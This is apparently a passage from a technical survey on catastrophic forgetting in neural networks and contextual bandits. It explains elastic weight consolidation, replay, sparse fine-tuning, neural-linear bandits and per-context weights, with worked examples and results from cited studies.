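1. Train the network on task A and save its final weights, θ*.
2. Estimate how important each weight i is to A. For each example, find the slope of the log-probability of the network's answer with respect to that weight, and square it. The average of these squares is the weight's importance, F_i, a quantity known as the Fisher information.
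3. Train on task B with a penalty for moving important weights:

loss = L_B(θ) + Σ over weights i of (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and more important weights have stiffer springs. If one weight has an importance of 4 and another 0.01, moving each by 0.5 adds 0.5λ to the loss for the first and 0.00125λ for the second. For a third task, the learner adds another penalty centred on the weights it had after learning task B.

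The formula comes from treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. The data from A give a probability distribution over the weights, which serves as the starting point for learning B. This distribution is too complicated to calculate for a real network, so EWC approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight, narrower for more important weights. This takes little computation, but it misses cases where changes to two weights do harm only in combination.

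Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. Each task applied a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as soon as it began learning the second. A penalty that protected all weights equally reduced the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned each new task and retained the old ones. Earlier methods had handled at most two such tasks, but with EWC the error rate rose only modestly over a longer sequence.

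Their second test was closer to a schedule of recurring contexts. An agent played ten Atari games in random order, staying on each for a long stretch and returning to it several times. Each game was worth up to 1 point, awarded for playing at human level, for a maximum of 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agent learned several games but still scored less than ten separate networks would have.

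Besides the EWC penalty, the agent had a module that worked out from the screen which game it was playing, a separate store of recent experience for each game, and a few weights in each layer used for only one game. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved its score only modestly, since it could usually work this out for itself. The experiment therefore shows what EWC can do when the agent can recognise the context.

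Later methods estimate importance during training instead of afterwards. Friedemann Zenke and colleagues proposed one such method, synaptic intelligence, in 2017. At every training step, it multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to each weight by the distance the weight moves. The sum of these products over all steps shows how much that weight's movement contributed to lowering the loss. The penalty has the same form as in EWC, so both methods share the limitation described next.

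### Identical inputs, opposite choices

In the two-arm bandit with a hidden context, the learner's input is the same in A and B, so a network with fixed weights chooses arm 1 with the same probability p in both. Its regret per trial is 0.6(1 − p) in A and 0.6p in B. These sum to 0.6 for any p, so every setting of the weights averages 0.3 regret per trial over equal blocks, the same as random choice.

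A penalty can only decide which context bears the loss. Suppose the learner has one value per arm, has learned A, and now trains both arms fully in B with an EWC penalty. Each weight has an importance of 1 here, so each value settles at (value in B + λ × value in A) / (1 + λ):

| Penalty λ | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Regret per trial in B | Regret per trial when A returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6 |
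| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last column gives the regret before the learner has had time to relearn. A learner of this kind can do well in both contexts only by relearning, which a strong penalty prevents. In the earlier example with ten switches, the forgetful learner with one table of values had a regret of 132. A learner that kept its strategy for A perfectly would forget nothing, but if the blocks lasted 100 trials, it would lose 60 in each of the five B blocks, for a total regret of 300, more than twice as much.

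Even a mild penalty can stop a bandit learner from switching arms. In the earlier example, which had no penalty, a single early pull of arm 2 eventually made the learner switch. With λ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, arm 1's value never falls below 0.4 on average, and arm 2 needs about five pulls in a row to overtake it. If the learner explores only occasionally, the penalty pulls arm 2's value back towards 0.2 between pulls, and the learner may stay on the wrong arm for the whole block.

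### What a signal changes

A signal removes the conflict, because one set of weights can respond differently to different inputs. The earlier learner with cues for A and B has a cue strength of 0.5 and so an overlap of 0.8. After training in A, arm 1 has a weight of 0.64 on the constant input, 0.32 on A's cue and 0 on B's cue. With the squared-error loss, a weight's importance is the average square of its input, so the importances of these three weights are 1, 0.25 and 0. EWC therefore holds the weight on the constant input in place and leaves the weight on B's cue free to move.

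To predict 0.2 for arm 1 in B, the learner can set that free weight to −0.88, since 0.64 − 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.2. For arm 2, it needs a weight of 1.28. Neither change affects the predictions in A, so when A returns, the gap between the arms is still 0.6. Without the penalty it was −0.264, and the learner chose the wrong arm.

Protecting important weights slows learning. If the weight on the constant cannot move, each step in B corrects only a fraction 1 − κ of the error it would otherwise correct, where κ is the overlap. Learning B then takes about 1/(1 − κ) times as long, which is five times as long here, and the extra time grows without limit as the cue gets weaker. The learner has more regret on its first visit to B but less on every later return to A.

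A large network has no separate weight for each cue, and its importance scores are only estimates. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their scores by adding random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one Atari game. Noise that mostly avoided the important weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the scores were informative. But noise confined to changes that the scores rated as completely harmless did just as much damage as noise that mostly avoided the important weights, so EWC had underestimated how much some weights mattered.

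The value of a signal also shows up in image tests. A common benchmark, split MNIST, divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and trains a network on one pair at a time. *A Methodology-Oriented Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports the final accuracy of an EWC-type method under three conditions:

| What the network must do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
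| Choose between two digits, knowing which pair they come from | 99.0% |
| Say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, without knowing the pair | 65.4% |
| Choose among all ten digits | 20.6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, 50% and 10%. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) found the same pattern and concluded that EWC and synaptic intelligence fail completely when the network must also identify the task.

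The identical-inputs argument doesn't explain the two lower scores. A 3 looks different from an 8, so one fixed network could classify every digit correctly, and networks trained on shuffled digits do. Training with the penalty failed to find such a solution. A hidden-context bandit is even harder because no fixed network can choose correctly in every context.

### Does a network need a route for context?

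*Context Channel Capacity* tries to turn the need for a signal into a general law. It considers methods that use a context signal c to set the weights θ(c) with which the network makes its predictions. The context channel capacity, C, is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the weights can carry about the signal:

C = max over distributions of c of I(c; θ(c))

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about the other. A method that uses the same weights for every task has a capacity of zero. The main theorem states that with K equally likely tasks,

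forgetting ≥ (1 − C / log₂K) × maximum forgetting

whenever C is below log₂K. Five tasks need log₂5, or about 2.32 bits. With a capacity of zero, forgetting should be at its maximum whatever the training method.

The paper tests this on split MNIST, with the network choosing among all ten digits. Forgetting is the average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks from their best level:

| Method | Measured use of context | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
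|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 18.7% | 97.1% |
| EWC | None | 18.9% | 97.6% |
| Synaptic intelligence | None | 16.4% | 97.1% |
| Learning without forgetting (copies the old network's outputs) | None | 24.2% | 54.8% |
| Replay of 200 stored examples per task | None | 85.9% | 12.5% |
| CFlow (adjusts weights from a learned starting point) | None | 92.4% | 6.1% |
| Hypernetwork, told the task | Strong | 98.8% | 0% |
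| Hypernetwork, infers the task from a batch of images | Strong | 98.9% | 0% |

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network, so it can produce a different set for each task.

The paper presents these results as perfect support for the theorem, but they contradict it. Ordinary training forgets 97%, so under the theorem every method with no capacity must forget about that much. Three of the six such methods forget far less, and CFlow forgets only 6%.

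Part of the problem is a step in the proof, which uses Fano's inequality to limit how accurately a task can be identified from incomplete information. At zero capacity, the inequality gives an error rate of at least (log₂K − 1) / log₂(K − 1) for K tasks, which is 0.66 for five tasks. The proof then drops the −1 and raises the minimum to 1. This minimum is too high, because random guessing among five tasks is wrong only 80% of the time.

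Even with the −1 restored, the proof would still imply at least 64% forgetting. Its larger mistake is to assume that a network needs different weights for each task and fails whenever its weights don't identify the task. This is false for digits, because the image shows which digit it is. It is also false for the signalled bandit, where the learner with cues uses the same weights in both contexts. The learner's capacity is therefore zero, yet with EWC it can keep both strategies intact.

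The comparison between methods is also uneven. The hypernetworks trained on all five tasks jointly, in random order, while EWC and the other penalty methods trained on each task once, in sequence. The paper acknowledges that joint training avoids sequential forgetting by construction, so the hypernetworks' zero forgetting does not show that adding a route for context would protect a network that learns its tasks in sequence. EWC also ran with only one penalty strength, λ = 400, and without information about the current task, the condition in which it was already known to fail.

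For a bandit with two hidden contexts, the theorem's lower limit on forgetting is zero, because two contexts need only log₂2 = 1 bit and the restored −1 cancels it. The direct calculation is simpler and gives a stronger result, since it shows that regret in A and B always adds up to 0.6.

The paper's test for whether a network uses its context signal is more useful than its theorem. The test gives the network the wrong task's signal and measures how far accuracy falls. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 1.2% for the hypernetwork given the task identity. CFlow's accuracy didn't change, so it had learned to ignore its context input. An experimenter could run the same check on a signalled bandit by showing the light for A during a block of B.

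The hypernetwork that wasn't told its task inferred it from the average brightness and variation of a batch of images. This worked for digits but not for photographs of objects, where batches from different tasks looked almost alike. Its accuracy on the photographs was 54.4%, compared with 77.7% for a hypernetwork told the task. Inferring the task from the training gradients instead raised accuracy to 77.0%, but this required the correct labels at test time. A bandit learner with constant inputs can infer its task only from its rewards.

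### Limiting changes in large language models

Researchers also apply the idea of limited change to large language models. Fine-tuning, which is further training after the main training run, can erode skills that these models already have.

A common way to limit how much training changes a model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It freezes the model's weight matrices, adds to each the product of two much thinner matrices, and trains only the thin ones. For a 2,048 by 8,192 matrix, using thin matrices of rank 32 means training about 328,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But every input still passes through the added matrices, so training on one subject can change the answers on another.

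Sparse memory fine-tuning restricts the change to weights that few other inputs use. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a model with 1.3 billion weights by a table of a million memory slots. Each word the model processes reads only 128 or so of them. Before each training step, the method scores every slot:

score = (slot's share of reads in this batch) × log[(N + 1) / (number of background batches that read the slot + 1)]

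The background is N = 1,000 batches of ordinary text. Suppose one slot receives 2% of the reads in a batch but also appears in 900 background batches, while another receives 0.4% and appears in only one. The first scores about 0.002 and the second about 0.025, so the second ranks higher for training. The method then updates only the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and then tested it on a separate set of general questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates, which learned the new facts at least as well. Updating every slot that a batch read caused more forgetting than updating only the selected ones, so the choice of slots mattered as well as the table. The sparse method used a simpler optimiser than the others, but it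 still forgot less when all used the same one.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), a smaller follow-up, added memory tables to an existing model with 0.5 billion weights. Sparse updates again did less harm than ordinary fine-tuning. A new scoring rule, based on how surprising a slot's use was, helped on one set of questions, but the original rule retained more on another.

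These results do not carry over to a reversal. The input determines which slots the model reads, so the model reads the same slots for a question whether the right answer is the old one or the new one. Learning the new answer means overwriting the slots that hold the old one, and the scoring rule selects those slots if other text rarely uses them. The method therefore protects unrelated knowledge but not the old answer to the same question. A context signal in the question could lead the model to read different slots, but Lin and colleagues tested only the learning of facts.

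### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method also affects how much a language model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two on several models. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, these were the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

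| Training task | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: loss on other tasks | Reinforcement: gain on task | Reinforcement: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. Chen and colleagues traced the difference to where the training answers came from. A simpler reinforcement method forgot about as little but learned less. Supervised training also forgot little when the current model wrote new answers for each pass through the data. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) likewise found that supervised training on answers produced during reinforcement learning greatly reduced forgetting.

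In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the best predictor of forgetting they tested was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models on the new task, which measures how much their probabilities for each answer differ. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. The weight change multiplied by Fisher importance, which EWC penalises, explained only 58% in the image experiment. Two networks can therefore change their important weights by similar amounts but forget quite different amounts.

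One proposed explanation is that many different models can solve the new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the old model. In the image experiment, the network had to classify digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of a 4. Reinforcement learning let the network keep whichever even digit it was already most likely to output, while supervised labels could force it to switch.

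The KL rule did not always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two methods on a model with 3 billion weights that was learning to answer science questions, and also found that KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind the model's earlier skills, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

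When a reversal leaves the inputs identical, no solution to the new task lies near the old one. Suppose a learner chooses arm 1 with 95% probability in A. To do equally well in B, it must choose arm 2 with 95% probability. The KL divergence between these two strategies is 0.95 ln 19 − 0.05 ln 19, or about 2.65, and no strategy closer to the old one performs as well in B. Reinforcement learning also starts slowly here because the learner initially picks the rewarded arm on only 5% of trials.

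A simulation by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They represented a model's answers as a bell curve that began over the old task and had to move to cover a new one. With only one curve, reinforcement learning lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old task, and supervised training lost 0.64. With two curves, reinforcement learning moved the spare curve to the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while supervised training lost 0.12. A bandit learner that cannot see the context and keeps one value per arm resembles the single curve, because it cannot store a second strategy.

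## Does replaying old experience solve the problem?

Replay mixes stored or regenerated old data with the new data so that the network keeps training on the old strategy. It works well when the input shows which context is active. When the context is hidden, the old data conflict with the new data, and replay can cause more regret than forgetting does.

### How replay restores the missing correction

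A learner that uses replay keeps a buffer, which is a store of past trials. Each entry records the input, the arm the learner pulled and the reward. At every training step, the learner draws some entries from the buffer and trains on them together with new trials. After a switch from A to B, it minimises

loss = L_B + λ × L_A

where L_B is the loss on new data from B, L_A is the loss on stored data from A, and λ sets how much the old data count. EWC's penalty keeps important weights close to their old values. Replay constrains only the network's answers, so the weights can move anywhere that still gives the right answers for A.

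A training step now moves the weights by −η(g_B + λg_A), and the loss on A changes by about

−η (g_A · g_B + λ g_A · g_A)

The term g_A · g_A is never negative, so the replayed data always push the loss on A down. In the earlier two-weight network, a step on B alone lowers the loss on B by 0.1 and raises the loss on A by 0.01. With replay and λ = 1, the step lowers the loss on B by 0.09 and the loss on A by 0.04. A λ of 0.2 would be enough to stop the loss on A from rising.

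Replay has no effect until training on B causes errors in A, because g_A is zero while the network still predicts the stored data perfectly. For example, suppose the learner with cues for A and B and an overlap of 0.8 trains both arms at each step on new data from B and stored data from A, with λ = 1. The gap between the arms in A shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.24 and then returns to 0.6, whereas without replay it ended at −0.264. However, the learner needs about 30% more steps with replay before it prefers arm 2 in B.

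Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, tested replay on three tasks that took turns in a simulated 3D world. Their method, CLEAR, drew half of its training data from a buffer. It also penalised the network if its action probabilities on a replayed input drifted from those it had when it stored the input. The scores below are averages over the whole run, so a drop after a switch lowers them, much as it raises regret:

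| Training | Finding objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One task at a time, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the drift penalty | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replayed data only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

With CLEAR, the agent's performance resumed at almost its previous level whenever a task returned. CLEAR also learned a fourth task equally well whether the task appeared early or late in the run. An agent that trained only on replayed data learned the fourth task less well the later it appeared, because the new task then made up a smaller share of the buffer.

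### What replay costs

Replaying one old trial for each new one doubles the number of training examples. Memory use grows with every trial unless the learner caps the buffer, but the cap can be quite low. Reducing CLEAR's buffer from 50 million entries to 5 million barely changed its scores.

A capped buffer that drops its oldest entries first loses its data on any context that is absent for long enough. In the simulated parking tasks described earlier, soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a buffer, stored the latest million steps, enough for two tasks. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the algorithm kept its earlier skills only while enough samples from those tasks remained in the buffer.

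A random sample of the whole history has a different weakness, because long tasks fill most of the buffer. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that spent 0.4 million steps on one task and 2.4 million on another, with a buffer that could hold 0.4 million entries. A random sample would leave the first task about a seventh of the buffer, and the agent lost its skill at that task.

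*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that even a network trained on all its past data can forget a task if the noise from later tasks outweighs that task's signal. Large stores of old data can also slow new learning. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that they reduced forgetting in image classifiers but weakened the learning signal from new tasks. If a learner samples uniformly from 10,000 old trials and 100 new ones, only about 1% of its training data is new.

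### Generated replay and distillation

A learner can also generate old data instead of storing it. In deep generative replay, a second network learns to imitate past examples, which saves storage but requires extra training and a large enough network. Distillation trains the current network to match the output probabilities of an older copy of itself. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that protection against forgetting depends on how much of the earlier learning the stored or generated data preserve.

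Language models don't need a second network for replay, because they can write samples of their own training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues taught a small model four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and reversing digits. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on the earlier tasks. The forgetting disappeared when the model also trained on examples generated by a frozen copy of itself.

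However, generated data cannot create spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights that had trained on 100 billion words and word fragments could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. Marek and colleagues also found that matching the old model's probabilities worked better than training on the text alone. When the text came from a different model's training data, training on it without matching probabilities caused more forgetting than no replay.

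### When old rewards contradict new ones

Now hide the context, so that the learner keeps a single value for each arm. If a share ρ of its training rewards comes from A and the rest from B, each value settles at the average of the rewards in the mixture:

arm 1 = 0.2 + 0.6ρ, arm 2 = 0.8 − 0.6ρ

Training on an even mixture of old and new experience gives both arms a value of 0.5. The learner then chooses at random and loses 0.3 per trial in either context. EWC with a penalty λ gives the same values as replay with ρ = λ/(1 + λ), so changing ρ, like changing λ, only shifts the loss between contexts.

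Stored rewards also slow adaptation. Suppose a learner has pulled arm 1 for 1,000 trials in A and stored every reward. In B, it trains on each new reward from arm 1 together with one random stored reward from that arm. After t trials in B, arm 1's value settles around

0.2 + 0.3 × 1,000 / (1,000 + t)

This is 0.5 just after the switch. In the earlier example without replay, the learner changed arms once arm 1's value fell below 0.26, after 22 pulls. With replay, arm 1's value takes about 4,000 pulls to fall that far. Frequent exploration would shorten the delay by raising arm 2's value.

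*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) reports the same averaging in a simulated pendulum. One task rewarded holding the pendulum at +90° and the other at −90°, and the tasks alternated every 20,000 steps. An agent with one shared replay buffer learned to hold it at 0°, which was wrong for both tasks. On five mazes that could look alike at the start, an agent with one shared buffer typically scored 0.01, though some runs did much better. An agent with a separate buffer and output layer for each maze scored 0.99.

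CLEAR avoided this problem because the three tasks it was trained on barely conflicted. A single network trained on all of them at once did about as well as three separate networks. Rolnick and colleagues distinguish forgetting from interference between incompatible tasks, such as learning to drive on both the left and the right. A hidden-context bandit has both problems, and replay addresses only the forgetting.

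Choosing which entries to replay can make the conflict worse. Many systems favour entries with large prediction errors, on the theory that the learner can learn the most from them. Once the learner's estimate of arm 1's value has reached 0.2 in B, it differs from stored rewards from A by 0.68 on average and from rewards from B by 0.32, so the learner would replay the outdated entries about twice as often. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes this effect in simulated robots. Its method changes the priorities after detecting a change in the environment, and improved performance by 11.54% over the best existing replay methods.

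Deleting old entries from the replay buffer removes data that conflicts with the current task but brings back the forgetting. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) found that outdated entries harmed an agent's predictions after its rewards changed. When the researchers cleared the buffer at the change, the agent forgot what it had learned about places it no longer visited. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the best buffer size depended on the interval between changes, which a learner usually doesn't know. Some online bandits discard old data anyway. In simulations modelled on email campaigns, *RIE-Greedy* (2026) kept only the latest 4,500 observations.

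A more selective rule deletes old entries only if they come from situations close to the current one. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) used it to help agents adapt when rewards changed in one part of their environment. In a bandit with constant inputs, every entry comes from the same situation, so this rule would delete all the stored experience from A.

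Outdated data may also explain only part of why agents adapt slowly. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) trained a simulated ant on ground whose friction kept alternating. Soft actor-critic struggled. Smaller replay buffers, which held less outdated data, helped in some conditions but did not restore lasting adaptation.

### What tagging repairs

Tagging each stored reward with its context removes the contradiction. The learner trains its estimate for arm 1 towards 0.8 in context A and 0.2 in context B, and a network that receives the tag as an input can learn both values. If a light signals the context, the stored input already contains the tag, which is why ordinary replay worked for the learner with cues.

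In a hidden-context bandit, the learner has to infer each trial's context tag, and wrong tags bring back some of the averaging across contexts. If a fraction m of the rewards stored under A come from B, the gap between the arms in A shrinks to 0.6(1 − 2m). A learner that mislabels the first five trials of every 100-trial block has m = 0.05 and a gap of 0.54, which is still ample, but the gap shrinks as m grows and reaches zero at m = 0.5.

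If a learner keeps a separate table of values for each context, or a separate posterior as in the experiment by Naghdi and Baheri, correct context tags are enough to prevent forgetting and replay is unnecessary. Replay with tags is useful when contexts share weights.

### Neural-linear bandits

Forgetting can also occur in a bandit whose context never changes. In a neural-linear bandit, a deep network turns each input into a short list of numbers called features, taken from its last hidden layer. A linear model for each arm predicts the reward as a weighted sum of these features, and the learner explores by using Thompson sampling on the linear models.

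The linear part makes uncertainty easy to calculate. For each arm, the learner keeps a matrix

Φ = I + Σ φφᵀ

where φ is the column of features for an input, φᵀ is the same list written as a row, I is the identity matrix, and the sum covers every trial on which the learner pulled the arm. Its uncertainty about the arm's reward for an input with features φ is proportional to s, where

s² = φᵀ Φ⁻¹ φ

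Suppose the learner has pulled an arm 99 times on inputs with features (1, 0). Then Φ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and s is 0.1 for such an input. If the network then trains further and gives the same input the features (0, 1), the old matrix gives s = 1, as if the learner had never tried the arm on this input. The learner will explore the arm again although it already knows the arm's reward. Conversely, an unfamiliar input may receive the features (1, 0), making the learner confident without any evidence.

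Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, solved this by keeping all the data. Each time they updated the network, they recalculated the features of every past input and rebuilt the linear models. They also tried a limited buffer but abandoned it after seeing signs of catastrophic forgetting. They compared many ways of combining neural networks with Thompson sampling and found the neural-linear approach robust and easy to tune.

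Recalculating the features of every past trial after each retraining takes a lot of computation in long runs. If the network retrains every 400 trials, a run of 4,000 trials requires 22,000 feature calculations, and a run of a million trials requires about 1.25 billion.

### Likelihood matching

Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, proposed a way to keep the old uncertainty with only a small buffer. Their method, likelihood matching, adjusts the linear models so that the predicted reward for each stored input has the same mean and uncertainty under the new features as under the old ones. It works as follows:

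1. The learner chooses arms by Thompson sampling on the current features, and stores the latest 100 trials for each arm.
2. Every 400 trials, it pauses and calculates the uncertainty s_j for each stored input j, using the old features and the old matrix.
3. It trains the network on the buffer for 800 small batches and calculates the new features φ_j of the stored inputs.
4. It takes the weights of the network's last layer as the starting estimate of each linear model's weights.
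5. For each arm, it finds the matrix M that minimises Σ (φ_jᵀ M φ_j − s_j²)², under the condition that M never gives a negative uncertainty. M takes the place of Φ⁻¹.
6. It restarts the linear models from these estimates and adds the data in the buffer.

In step 5 of the small example, the learner looks for a matrix that gives the features (0, 1) an s² of 0.01, the value that (1, 0) had under the old matrix. The old matrix summarises trials that have left the buffer, so the learner keeps some of what it learned from them.

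The main test used the Statlog space shuttle measurements mentioned earlier, from which the learner picks one of seven radiator states. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each method ran for 4,000 trials, with results averaged over 10 runs. Without matching, the regret peaks described earlier appeared after each round of training. Matching only the mean (step 4) left the peaks in place, while matching the uncertainty as well greatly reduced them. The peaks arose because the learner had lost its record of how much it had explored, so it tried poor arms again each time the features changed.

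Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor developed an online version in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*. It takes one small training step per trial, updating the network and the matrix on the same batch. This avoids solving step 5 exactly, which had taken a laptop 10 to 30 seconds per arm. They compared it with other methods on 11 sets of real data, scoring each so that 0 is random choice and 1 is the best method on that set:

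| Method | Data kept | Statlog | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-linear | Everything | 0.978 | 0.914 |
| Matching mean and uncertainty | 100 trials per arm | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Matching the mean only | 100 trials per arm | 0.933 | 0.572 |
| No matching | 100 trials per arm | 0.916 | 0.588 |

Full matching beat no matching on all 11 sets. On Statlog the difference was modest, so the sharp regret peaks caused only a small total loss. The comparison with the learner that kept all the data is harder to interpret, because that learner retrained only every 400 trials while the others trained on every trial. Full matching did much worse than that learner on one set, which involved epileptic seizures, scoring 0.684 against 1.

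Likelihood matching assumes that a fixed rule links inputs to rewards. After a switch from context A to context B, it would carry the learner's confidence about A into B. The learner would then be sure of outdated predictions, and new rewards would change them slowly.

Recent bandits still use the neural-linear design. *MASPOB* (2026), which tunes the prompts of teams of AI agents, combines a network's features with a linear estimate of uncertainty because it is limited to 50 evaluations. Over 45 rounds, its linear uncertainty estimate fell by 72%, compared with 22% for a fully neural alternative. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026) avoids the problem of changing features by calculating uncertainty from the raw inputs, which stay the same as the network trains. This estimate may be less accurate when the reward depends on the raw inputs in a highly non-linear way.

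### Replay when the tasks stay fixed

Language models can also forget even when their training tasks don't change. One common form of reinforcement learning compares several of the model's answers to the same question, so a question provides no training signal if the answers are all right or all wrong. The questions that train the model therefore change as it learns, even if the full set of questions stays the same.

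Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated the effect of this changing mixture. They saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and trained fresh copies of the model on them, either in their original order or shuffled. They measured forgetting as the drop from the model's best success rate on each question to its final rate, averaged over questions. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. The largest gap was for a Llama model learning to write code, which lost 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one.

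They then added replay of past successes to reinforcement learning itself, favouring questions that the model had recently found hard. Forgetting fell in seven of eight settings. For a model with 8 billion weights learning mathematics, forgetting fell from 17.5 points to 4.5, and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%.

The exception was a set of arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits. With ordinary training, the model forgot little on these puzzles because it had not learned much. As it lost the ability to solve some of them, it stopped producing right answers that training could reinforce. Final accuracy was 31.8% without replay and 58.6% with it. A bandit learner gets stuck in a similar way if it never returns to an arm it has underrated.

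Replaying past successes works for puzzles because a correct answer stays correct. In a bandit with hidden contexts, replaying a success with arm 1 from context A teaches the wrong choice for context B.

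## Can a network keep one strategy per context and know which to use?

Penalties and replay both fit every strategy into one shared set of weights. A network can instead reserve some weights for each context, so that training in context B doesn't change the weights that hold the strategy for context A. This prevents overwriting, but the network must then select the right weights for the current context. A context signal can make that selection, but if the context is hidden, the network has to guess, and a wrong guess loses reward and trains the wrong weights.

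### Separate weights for each context

The simplest arrangement is one expert per context, where an expert is a complete network that acts and learns only in its own context. The learner with two tables of values works this way. Another arrangement uses less memory by sharing one network and giving each context its own mask, a list of 0s and 1s that multiplies the outputs of the hidden units. A unit multiplied by 0 contributes nothing in that context, and its outgoing weights receive no corrections there.

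Masks that share units still allow some interference. Suppose a network has 1,000 hidden units with fixed features, each context turns on a random 200 of them, and all active units have the same output. Two masks then share 40 units on average. A correction in B changes the outgoing weights of 200 units, 40 of which are also active in A, so the prediction in A moves by a fifth as much. This overlap, κ = 0.2, is well below the threshold of 0.618 at which the two-arm learner starts choosing the wrong arm. After full training in A and then in B, the gap between the arms in A is 0.6(1 − 0.2 − 0.04) = 0.456. Masks with no shared units would reduce the overlap to zero, but 1,000 units allow only five such masks.

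Another option is to add a few units for each new context. Voina, Shea-Brown and Mihalas (2023), in *A biologically inspired architecture with switching units can learn to generalize*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits on two kinds of background, random noise and photographs. Ordinary networks trained on one background and then the other became much worse at the first, whether they were shallow or deep. Their bottleneck-switching network adds "switching units" that stay off for the first background and turn on for the second. Training on the second background changes only the connections to and from these units, so with the units off, the network performs as well on the first background as it did before.

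Voina and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 10 switching units and found that a few were enough. The units worked mainly by suppressing hidden features that responded to the background. Their effect is close to adding a low-rank matrix to the weights, as LoRA does, except that the network can turn the addition off. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a second copy of the layer would add a million weights, while five switching units, each with 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing connections, would add 10,000.

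The team compared this design with EWC and with progressive networks, which add a new network for each task and connect it to the old ones. Only EWC forgot the first background. On the second background, the switching network was slightly more accurate than the other two at every level of digit transparency. It also worked on new backgrounds similar to those it had learned. The main design assumes that a signal turns the units on and off. The team also built a version in which an added module recognised the background and set the switch. This is possible because the background is visible in the image, whereas the input in a hidden-context bandit does not show the context.

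### What separation costs

Keeping a separate strategy for each context takes more memory with every new context, and what the network learns in one context doesn't carry over to the others. Suppose a bandit has ten arms, and switching from context A to context B swaps the values of two of them. A learner that starts an empty table for B has to learn all ten values again, although eight of its values from A are still right. Copying the table from A would leave only two values to correct. But in the two-arm task, where a switch swaps the two arms' values, the copy would give the learner the wrong initial preference.

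*Autonomous learning of multiple, context-dependent tasks* (Santucci, Montella and colleagues, 2020) describes C-GRAIL, a system for a simulated robot that teaches itself to reach objects while obstacles appear in different places. The system chooses which object to practise reaching by solving a bandit problem in which each object is an arm and the reward is how much the robot's skill improves with practice. This reward shrinks as the robot gets better, so the robot moves on to other objects.

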